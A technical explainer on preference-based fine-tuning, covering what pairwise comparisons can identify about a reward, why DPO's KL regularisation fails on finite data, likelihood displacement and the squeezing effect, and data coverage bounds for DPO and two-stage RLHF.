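The simplest form of that assumption is a linear reward, r(x,y) = η·φ(x,y), where φ is a list of features of the prompt and response and η is a list of weights. The difference in reward between two responses y and y' to the same prompt is then η·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y')), so fitting the model is a logistic regression on feature differences. Liu and colleagues point out that the data determine η only in directions that affect these differences. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, so the data can't determine its weight.

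The choice of pairs can also leave the weights of individual features undetermined. Suppose that in every comparison the more accurate response is also longer, and that the difference in length equals the difference in accuracy, each measured in its own units. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), which reward only accuracy, fit every comparison as well as weights of (0, 2), which reward only length. But the two give different rewards to a long, inaccurate response, which a policy may well produce.

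*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) builds this limit into its measure of error, which is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences between compared responses in the dataset. With d features and n comparisons, this error shrinks roughly like √(d/n) under maximum likelihood. In the example, it goes to zero even if the fitted model rewards length alone, because the measure ignores any direction in feature space along which the compared responses never differ.

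### The unit of reward

The assumed noise in annotators' judgements sets the unit of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two annotation errors is logistic with scale 1. If the true scale is s, the win probability is σ((r(x,y) − r(x,y'))/s). The comparisons then identify only r/s, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every probability unchanged.

This changes the meaning of β, because training on r/s with penalty β gives the same policy as training on r with penalty sβ. In the example with rewards (1, 0, 2), annotators with s = 2 prefer C to A only 62% of the time, and the fitted rewards are (0.5, 0, 1). With β = 1, the best response's share is then 33% instead of 47%. Setting β to 0.5 restores the 47%. Two laboratories that use the same β but whose annotators differ in consistency therefore apply different penalties relative to the true reward.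 Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that tuning both the reward scale and the KL coefficient is redundant, since only their ratio matters.

Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model with equal weights. If the helpfulness labels are twice as noisy as the harmlessness labels, helpfulness gets half the intended influence. Retuning β does not correct this imbalance.

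The ambiguity grows if the noise can vary. With several annotators of unknown reliability, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that a fixed set of linked comparisons determines the reward only up to a shift and a scale factor, which may be negative. The data fit equally well if every reward is reversed and every reliable annotator is treated as a contrarian, so the method needs a reliable majority and a suitable starting point to choose the right version. If the noise can differ freely from pair to pair, any reward function with the right order fits, because one can choose each pair's noise to match its win rate. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even the order cannot be identified if annotators may also have default choices unrelated to reward. Collecting more labels of the same kind or training a larger reward model does not remove this ambiguity.

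### If the noise is not logistic

The function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability is called the link. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic link σ, while the older Thurstone model assumes Gaussian errors and uses the cumulative normal distribution. The same preference probabilities imply different reward differences under the two links, and a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on those differences. The reward difference implied by a 99% preference is 4.2 times that implied by a 75% preference under the logistic link, and 3.4 times under the Gaussian link.

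Comparisons that share responses can reveal which link is right, but isolated pairs can't, since any win rate between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward difference under either link. If the Gaussian link is right and three responses are spaced one unit of reward apart, each adjacent pair splits 84 to 16, and the best response beats the worst 97.7% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the adjacent pairs would predict 96.6%. Fitting Bradley-Terry when its link is wrong therefore yields only the closest Bradley-Terry model, even with unlimited data. But the discrepancy is small, and detecting it takes at least several hundred comparisons of the same two responses.

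### Why large differences are hard to measure

Even with the right link function, some reward differences take far more comparisons to estimate than others. The slope of σ at a difference t is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is 0.25 at zero, about 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Where the curve is this flat, large changes in the reward difference barely change the win rate. At a difference of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons, and at 10 about once in 22,000.

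The standard error of a reward difference estimated from n comparisons of one pair is roughly 1/√(n·slope). The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce it to 0.1.

| True difference | Win rate of the better response | Slope of σ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2,200,000 |

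This is why guarantees about learning from comparisons contain exponential factors. The proofs usually bound the error in predicted probabilities first, then divide by the slope of the logistic function to bound the error in rewards. If rewards can differ by as much as R, this division can multiply the error by 2 + e^R + e^(−R), or roughly e^R. Sun and colleagues' bound for neural reward models includes this division, and they conclude that annotators should compare responses fairly close in reward. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) notes that widely spread scores push many predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, about a quarter of random pairs differ by more than 5.

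Exactly how bad a terrible response is often doesn't matter, but it does when two good responses have been compared only with that response and not with each other. If good responses A and B score 10 and 8 points above a terrible response C, A beats C in 99.995% of comparisons and B beats C in 99.97%, so a few careless labels can hide the two-point gap between A and B. In a direct comparison, the gap would be easy to see because A would beat B 88% of the time. Intermediate responses also make large gaps easier to measure. Measuring a ten-point gap to within 0.1 takes about 2.2 million direct comparisons, but only about 24,000 in total if the gap is divided into five steps of two points each.

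### Which ambiguities are harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward matters. It treats a data source as a function from the true reward to the data it would produce in unlimited quantity, and an application as a function from a reward to whatever one wants to compute, such as a policy. The ambiguity is harmless if rewards that produce the same data always give the same result in the application.

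For single responses with linked comparisons and a known noise scale, the test gives the following answers.

| Use of the reward | Changes that don't affect the result | Are win rates within each prompt enough? | Is the order within each prompt enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several responses | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Find the best policy for a given β | A constant for each prompt | Yes | No |
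| Rank policies by average reward on fixed prompts | A constant for each prompt, and a common positive scale | Yes | No |
| Compare answers to different prompts | Any increasing transformation of all scores together | No | No |

The second row describes RLHF and DPO. Two rewards share an optimal policy if and only if they predict the same comparisons, so under these conditions comparisons supply exactly the information the method needs.

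Skalse and colleagues work mainly with sequences of actions, where the return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards discounted. Noisy comparisons of complete sequences can't show whether a reward has been changed by potential shaping, which adds an amount when the agent enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. These changes cancel over a whole sequence, so the best policy stays the same. Similarly, for a language model that writes one token at a time, comparisons of full responses determine the total score up to a constant but not how to divide it among the tokens.

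Skalse and colleagues also show that a noisy judge can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. A judge who always picks the higher return reveals only the order, whereas the error rate of a Bradley-Terry judge also reveals the size of the difference. The size matters when actions have uncertain outcomes, because an agent choosing between a gamble and a safe action must know how much better the best outcome is than the middling one. But the advantage of noise depends entirely on knowing its form, and they acknowledge that real annotators are unlikely to match any assumed model perfectly.

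A reward that is good enough in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to both outcomes, and another assigns 4 to the first and −2 to the second. Both average 1, so an expert would behave the same under either. If the first outcome's probability rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 3.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from an expert's behaviour can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment's probabilities differ. Comparing the two outcomes directly would distinguish the reward functions.

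### What other kinds of label could add

Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the prompts' zero levels relative to one another. Zhu and colleagues say their results extend easily to such comparisons, and Sun and colleagues tested them using reward models as simulated annotators. With 40,000 labels, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to larger reward differences, which lead to fewer wrong labels. But a simulated annotator has a score for every answer, while a person may have no stable view on whether a poem is better than a proof. DPO also can't use these labels directly, because the β log Z(x) terms for two different prompts don't cancel.

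Information about preference strength offers another way to handle the link between reward differences and choice probabilities. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers this strength from signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. The method ranks comparisons by inferred strength, but only within groups such as one annotator's labels, because some people are faster than others. It then fits rewards whose differences follow this ranking. Under suitable assumptions, such rankings determine rewards up to a shift and a scale without using win rates. On synthetic data, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times removed this benefit.

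Labels need a known unit to fix the scale as well. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* proves that graded labels can supply one if each grade corresponds to a known margin in reward units and all of a prompt's comparisons share one noise scale, s. In a simple version, training fits the reward difference minus the margin, divided by s. Adding the results for A against B and B against C, then subtracting the result for A against C, cancels the rewards and leaves a known combination of margins divided by s. This determines s unless the margins cancel too. The developer still has to decide how many reward units "much better" represents. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead adds labels for single responses relative to two anchors, and proves that under Gaussian noise these determine both the average reward and the noise of each response.

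## Why does DPO's regularization fail on a finite dataset?

A typical preference dataset has one label per pair. If 60% of people prefer one response but a developer asks only one person, the recorded win rate is either 100% or 0%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that at either extreme, β no longer limits how far DPO moves the policy, and proposed a different loss.

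### One pair with one label

For a single comparison, let h be the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses:

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

This gap, h, is zero when training starts, and e^h is the factor by which training has changed the odds of y_w against y_l. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βh), which equals log(1 + e^(−βh)). The loss decreases as h grows and approaches zero only as h goes to infinity, so no finite h minimizes it. Since π(y_w|x) cannot exceed 1, h can go to infinity only if the probability of y_l goes to zero.

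β affects only how large h must be to reach a given loss. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.01 once the odds have changed by a factor of 99. With β = 0.1, this takes a factor of about 10^20. In both cases a still larger gap lowers the loss further.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 100% implies an infinite difference in reward, which no finite KL penalty can outweigh. The same labels push a reward model towards extreme scores. But unlike DPO, two-stage RLHF stops fitting the reward model before it trains the policy, so the KL penalty acts on fixed, finite rewards.

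Labeling each pair several times would help if annotators sometimes disagreed. When y_w wins a share p of the labels, the loss is lowest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/β, which is finite unless p is 0 or 1. But most datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the combined label, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out.

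### IPO: a squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the unbounded Bradley-Terry reward with a win rate, the probability that a response beats a random response from the source that supplied the comparisons. IPO keeps the KL penalty, so the optimal policy is still proportional to π_ref·exp(reward/β). The gap h between two responses is therefore their difference in win rate divided by β, which cannot exceed 1/β.

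Suppose the source produces only y_w and y_l, equally often, and y_w always beats y_l. A response wins half the time against a copy of itself, so the win rate is 3/4 for y_w and 1/4 for y_l. The optimal gap is (3/4 − 1/4)/β = 1/(2β).

Training doesn't require anyone to compute these win rates. IPO counts each comparison in both orders and sets a target of 1/β when the first response wins and 0 when it loses. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² equals (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, so the IPO loss is the average over the dataset of

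(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, which changes the odds by a factor of about 148. Increasing the gap beyond 5 raises the loss. The next table shows the optimal gaps for one pair with repeated labels and β = 0.1.

| Share of labels won by y_w | Optimal gap under DPO | Optimal gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

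IPO gains stability by compressing strong preferences, but as a result, win rates of 90% and 99% lead to similar policies. If Bradley-Terry holds, IPO also doesn't converge to the policy RLHF is designed to find, even with unlimited data.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to IPO in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. With β = 0.1, IPO sets each gap to 5, so A and C are 10 apart. Adding a comparison in which A beats C should increase confidence that A is better, but it shrinks their gap to 6.7. Yet 6.7 is the correct value by IPO's own standard. When the source produces all three responses equally often, A's win rate is 5/6 and C's is 1/6, and dividing the difference by β gives 6.7. The gap was 10 only because the comparison between A and C was missing, so IPO's result depends on which pairs people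 happened to compare.

### How the two losses behave in training

Because σ is nearly flat at large reward differences, those differences are hard to measure, and a policy can have nearly the lowest possible logistic loss while still being far from the intended one. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves a bound on the KL divergence between the intended policy and the trained one that gets worse as the loss's curvature shrinks. The logistic loss's curvature shrinks exponentially as the reward difference grows, while the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

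They tested both losses on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. With DPO's logistic loss, the summaries improved until about step 2,000 and then became much worse. With the squared loss, they improved at a similar rate at first and stayed good. By the end, the average gap was about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. A gap of 73 means the odds have changed by a factor of more than 10^31.

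This is good evidence that unlimited gaps accompany the collapse, although it comes from one small model and one task. It doesn't show that the squared loss fits people's choices better. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the loss's natural probability model, in which the win rate rises linearly with the reward difference, is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

### Minimizers that favour unseen responses

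Limiting the gap leaves another problem, because both losses depend only on the relative probabilities of y_w and y_l. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the dataset contains only one comparison, in which A beats B.

| Response | In the data | π_ref | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | preferred | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10^−6 |
| B | rejected | 0.25 | 5 × 10^−21 | 10^−26 |
| C | absent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10^−6 |
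| D | absent | 0.25 | 0.25 | almost 1 |

Both policies make A 10^20 times as likely as B, so with β = 0.1 both have a DPO loss of 0.01. But Policy 2 nearly always answers D, which nobody has judged, and almost never gives A, the preferred answer.

Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume each response appears in only one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Driving the probability of every rejected response to zero then minimizes the DPO loss, as long as every preferred response keeps some positive probability, however small. The remaining probability can go anywhere, including to responses that never appear in the data. This holds for every β. IPO has the same weakness. Its loss is zero for a policy that gives A a probability of 10^−6, makes B 148 times less likely than A and answers D the rest of the time.

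Training may not find these minimizers. If each response has its own parameter, gradient descent only pushes apart the scores of the two responses in a pair. The scores of C and D don't change, so A's probability grows towards 1. In a real network, the same weights affect many responses, so changing one response's score also changes the scores of others.

Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a "bag-of-words" model, in which the probability of a text depends only on how often it contains each word. Suppose "the food was good" beats "the food was bad". The shared words cancel, so DPO only pushes the probability of "good" up and that of "bad" down. The preferred sentence becomes more likely until "good" makes up about a quarter of the model's output, then less likely because the other three words become rarer. In the limit, the model produces only the word "good".

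### When the preferred response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to similar or equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In each of their simplest experiments, a single prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single comparison. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went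 to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. These probabilities are averages over ten prompts, and the second in each pair is the lowest reached during training. Neither long responses nor conflicts between training examples can explain these falls. IPO gave similar results, as expected, because its loss fixes only the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities.

This happens because of how a language model computes token probabilities. The model represents the context as one vector and each token as another. Their inner product is the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This raises the logits most for tokens whose vectors point most strongly in that direction, and "No" may not be one of them.

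In a simplified example, each token has one coordinate that measures how negative its meaning is. "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and only the context vector changes. Moving the context vector away from "Never" and towards "No" means lowering its coordinate, which also moves it towards "Yes".

| Token | Position | Start | After a move of 1 | After a move of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 10% | 46% | 86% |
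| No (preferred) | 1 | 85% | 53% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to 126, so the DPO loss falls throughout training, but the model's answer changes to "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. It is based on the sum of the context vectors that the model produces before each token of a response. The score is the inner product of the preferred and dispreferred responses' sums, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The theory predicts more displacement when the score is high. Razin and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES score and trained on groups of 512 comparisons from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in groups with low scores. Similarity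 in wording, measured by edit distance, did not predict displacement.

In the most worrying result, training models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. Since the model already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the same prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

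Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusals more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. But keeping much more than 15% of the data brought the problem back, so the remedy requires discarding most of the data. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general chat models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

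### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland identified a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as a fall in the probability of every response except the one in which the model is most confident. The term is more specific than likelihood displacement because it describes where the probability goes, though some papers use the two as synonyms.

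The effect follows from how a model normalizes its probabilities. A gradient step that makes one token less likely raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The leading token gained eight percentage points, mostly from the two middle tokens, while the rejected token lost less than one.

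In DPO, this side effect cancels at the position where the two responses first differ, because training raises one token and lowers another in the same context. After that position the contexts differ, so the effect no longer cancels. Pushing down an "easy negative", a response that is already very unlikely, is especially wasteful. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, finds that squeezing occurs in exactly this case. DPO reduces the weight of pairs it already ranks correctly, but slowly if β is small. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 20, a pair still has about a quarter of its initial weight.

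*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes using an existing optimization method that penalizes such curvature, and shows theoretically that this reduces squeezing.

### When both probabilities should fall

A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be correct. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a better policy must move probability away from all of them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses that have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and people compare only the first two. With reward weights of (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The paper prints the weights in the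 opposite order, but that would make the third response the worst, and the argument requires it to be the best.

People prefer the second response to the first in 98.9% of comparisons, which implies a reward difference of 4.5. Because the reward is linear in the features, the third response's reward must be another 4.5 higher than the second's. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.01%, 1.1% and 98.9%. The probability of the response people preferred falls from 33% to 1.1%, and almost all the probability goes to the third response, which has the highest reward but which nobody has judged.

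Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 10,000 comparisons from half of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely. In a second simulation without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, whether they were good or bad.

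Song and colleagues' example has the same geometry as the one with "Yes", "No" and "Never". In both, training extrapolates along a line past the preferred response. The result is good in Song and colleagues' example because the reward keeps rising along the line, but bad in the other because the reward doesn't keep rising from "No" to "Yes". The comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, since they include no response beyond the preferred one. The coverage theorems concern what the data must cover for such extrapolation to be safe.

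Rafailov and colleagues proposed a simpler reason in 2024 why some decline in the log-probability of preferred responses may be unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If it then reproduces their distribution exactly, their log-probability changes on average by −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers it on average. Song and colleagues object that both responses more often come from the reference model. The inequality then applies only to preferred and rejected responses taken together, and the log-probability of the preferred ones can still rise.

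### What early stopping can and cannot fix

In practice nobody trains DPO until the loss reaches zero, and gradient descent approaches zero loss slowly. If each response has its own parameter, the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reducing the loss on a pair from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the gap but takes about a hundred times as many steps. Early stopping therefore provides much of the regularization that β was meant to provide, and Agarwal and colleagues' DPO runs performed best well before the collapse.

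Early stopping is less effective against displacement, which can begin with the first update. Razin and colleagues' theorems describe the direction of training at each moment in the limit of very small steps, so a lower learning rate doesn't remove the cause. Stopping early limits the damage, but the same stopping time applies to every pair. Fisch and colleagues point out that pairs of similar responses deteriorate quickly, possibly before training on more distinct pairs is complete.

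Stopping early also leaves many of the reference model's wrong rankings uncorrected. Chen and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested, including some trained with DPO or RLHF, gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in less than 60% of pairs. They also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. When the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected less than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

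If the reference model makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one, training corrects the ranking only when h, the increase in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, reaches c. The loss on that pair is then −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.13 to correct a pair with c = 20, and to 0.007 for one with c = 50. Long responses easily differ by this much, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response.

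A policy can rank some responses wrongly and still be optimal. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 5, the optimal policy gave response A twice the probability of C, although C had the higher reward. Chen and colleagues allow for this by calculating how many pairs a perfectly trained policy would rank correctly. On one dataset, the figure was 93% to 99% for a mid-range β, whereas the actual models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. The ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as an almost certain preference, which is the same mistake that undermines β in DPO.

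It is also difficult to choose when to stop training. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses rose together at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out comparisons was still improving. A developer who watches only that loss can therefore stop too late. To detect the decline, they have to generate new responses and have someone judge them.

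## How well must the training data cover possible responses?

A policy trained on comparisons can give responses that the dataset doesn't contain, and the DPO loss doesn't measure how good they are. Coverage describes how well accuracy on the data carries over to the policy's responses. It compares how often the policy gives a response with how often the source of the data gave it. If the policy gives a response 50 times as often as the source did, an error in that response's reward has 50 times as much weight under the policy as it had in training.

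To state this precisely, let e(x,y) be the error in a learned reward, and suppose the data come from the reference model. Then for any policy π,

E_π[e²] = E_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))·e²] ≤ C·E_ref[e²],

where E_π and E_ref average over responses from π and from the reference model, and C is the largest value of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Training can reduce the average error under the reference model, but the quality of the result depends on the average error under π.

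### Three definitions

Definitions of coverage differ in which policies they include. Global coverage includes all of them:

C_glo = max over all π, x and y of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

If π may be any distribution, the worst case is a policy that always gives the reference model's least likely response, so C_glo is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference model.

Coverage within a KL ball includes only policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most some number κ:

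C_KL = max over x, y and all π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Single-policy coverage includes only the good policy with which one compares the result, usually the optimal policy π*:

C* = max over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) replaces this maximum with the ratio's average over responses drawn from π*, which is never larger than the maximum. The next table applies the definitions to the earlier example, where the reference model gave three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the optimal policy gave them 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47.

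| Type of coverage | Policies included | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All | 5 |
| KL ball with κ = 0.5 | Those with a KL divergence of at most 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Single-policy, maximum | π* | 2.4 |
| Single-policy, average | π* | 1.5 |

A guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage is the most useful, because it holds even if the data barely cover the responses of bad policies. Known methods obtain this guarantee through pessimism, which neither DPO nor standard two-stage RLHF includes.

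In practice, the compared responses often come from other models. The ratio's denominator must then be the probability under the data source, which a developer may not know. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4.

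### Coverage of long responses

The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose a policy makes each token of a 200-token response 1.1 times as likely as the reference model does, for instance 55% instead of 50%. The ratio for the whole response is then 1.1^200, or about 1.9 × 10^8. To keep it below 10, the average ratio per token must stay below about 1.012.

Global coverage is unrealistic for responses of a hundred tokens if every distribution counts. There are roughly 10^470 such responses, so at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less, and C_glo is at least 10^470. A real network can express only some distributions, which lowers the figure by an unknown amount.

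A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee small ratios either, because it averages the log ratio over responses, while coverage is the largest ratio. Suppose a policy gives the earlier 200-token response 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference model. The ratio for that response is still 1.9 × 10^8, but the KL divergence is 0.18. Song and colleagues note that if the KL divergence is limited to κ, the ratio for a response can be as large as exp(κ/π(y|x)), which grows very quickly as the response becomes rarer under π.

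These figures assume that responses are unrelated. If responses share features, data about some of them provide information about the others. In the earlier example with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), people compared only the first two responses, so the ratio for the third is infinite. But the reward was linear in the features, and the three responses are equally spaced along a line, so an error of 0.1 in the learned reward difference between the first two leads to an error of only 0.2 between the first and third. Extrapolation was safe in this case because the data covered the only direction in which the features vary.

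Some theorists therefore define coverage through features or rewards. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compare how much each combination of features varies under two policies, and note that the resulting constant can be far smaller than the largest ratio. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) measure how much two candidate rewards can disagree about any one response, relative to their typical disagreement on the data. For linear rewards with d features, a well-chosen data source keeps the square of this quantity on the order of d, however many responses there are. Both definitions help only if the assumed features are right, which they were not in the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never".

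*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the original DPO paper doesn't consider which distribution generated the compared responses. It also says that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for state-of-the-art models.

### Why DPO needs more coverage than two-stage RLHF

Song and colleagues proved that the two methods need different kinds of coverage. They assume that both learn the reward with an average squared error of at most ε on responses from the reference model. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward, adjusted by a constant for each prompt.

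Let J(π) be the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence, let r̂ be the learned reward, and let π̂ be the optimal policy for r̂. If r̂ were the true reward, π̂ would score at least as well as π*. Using this fact to eliminate the KL terms gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E[(r(x,y) − r̂(x,y)) − (r(x,y') − r̂(x,y'))],

where y comes from π* and y' comes from π̂. So the loss in quality depends only on errors in reward differences. But ε measures errors on responses from the reference model. Moving from that source to π* and π̂ multiplies the average squared error by at most C for each of the two responses, or C² in total, and taking the square root gives a bound proportional to C·√ε.

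This argument needs coverage of the trained policy π̂ as well as π*. Nothing in the assumptions restricts where DPO's policy ends up, so its bound must allow for every policy:

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo·√ε).

For two-stage RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the reward model's scores always lie between −R' and R'. Since π̂ = π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z, its KL divergence from the reference model is the average of r̂/β under π̂, minus the average of log Z over prompts. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the average of r̂/β under the reference model. Therefore

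KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R'/β.

If the true reward lies in the same range, π* satisfies the same limit. Both policies then belong to the KL ball with κ = 2R'/β, and

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O(C_KL·√ε).

C_KL is never larger than C_glo, so for the same ε the two-stage guarantee is at least as good as DPO's.

Both bounds are loose. In the example with three responses, C_glo is 5, and with ε = 0.01 the DPO bound, including its constant factor of √2, is 0.71. The optimal policy scores only 0.24 more than the reference model, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.001.

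The average squared error ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so reaching a given gap in J takes a number of comparisons proportional to (C/gap)². Zhao and colleagues reduce this to C/(β·gap) for coverage within a KL ball. Fewer comparisons are enough because the KL penalty gives J curvature, so a small error in the reward near the optimum lowers J only in proportion to the square of the error. With C = 100, β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, the number of comparisons needed falls from about 10^8 to about 10^5, ignoring other factors. However, their theorem is for a method that collects some of its comparisons from an intermediate policy, so it doesn't apply directly to a fixed dataset.

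Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the reference model rarely produces some responses that the optimal policy π* gives often. They prove that, for large enough n, no method that learns only from n comparisons of the reference model's responses can guarantee a KL divergence between π* and the policy it learns below the order of C/n, where C is their feature-based coverage. This lower bound applies both to DPO and to methods that train a separate reward model, and avoiding it requires new labels on responses from a better policy.

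### A policy that accurate rewards don't rule out

To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues construct a policy whose implicit reward is accurate but whose score is infinitely bad. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces A and B with probability one half each and never produces C. Let ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, and suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by √ε = 0.1.

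An implicit reward that is too low by 0.1 multiplies a response's probability by exp(−0.1/0.1) = e^(−1), or about 0.37. The optimal policy gives A and B a combined probability of 100%, so this policy gives them only 37%, and the remaining 63% must go to C.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | π* | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | any | 0 | 0.63 |

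The average squared error on the reference model's responses is exactly 0.01. But π/π_ref is infinite for C, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞.

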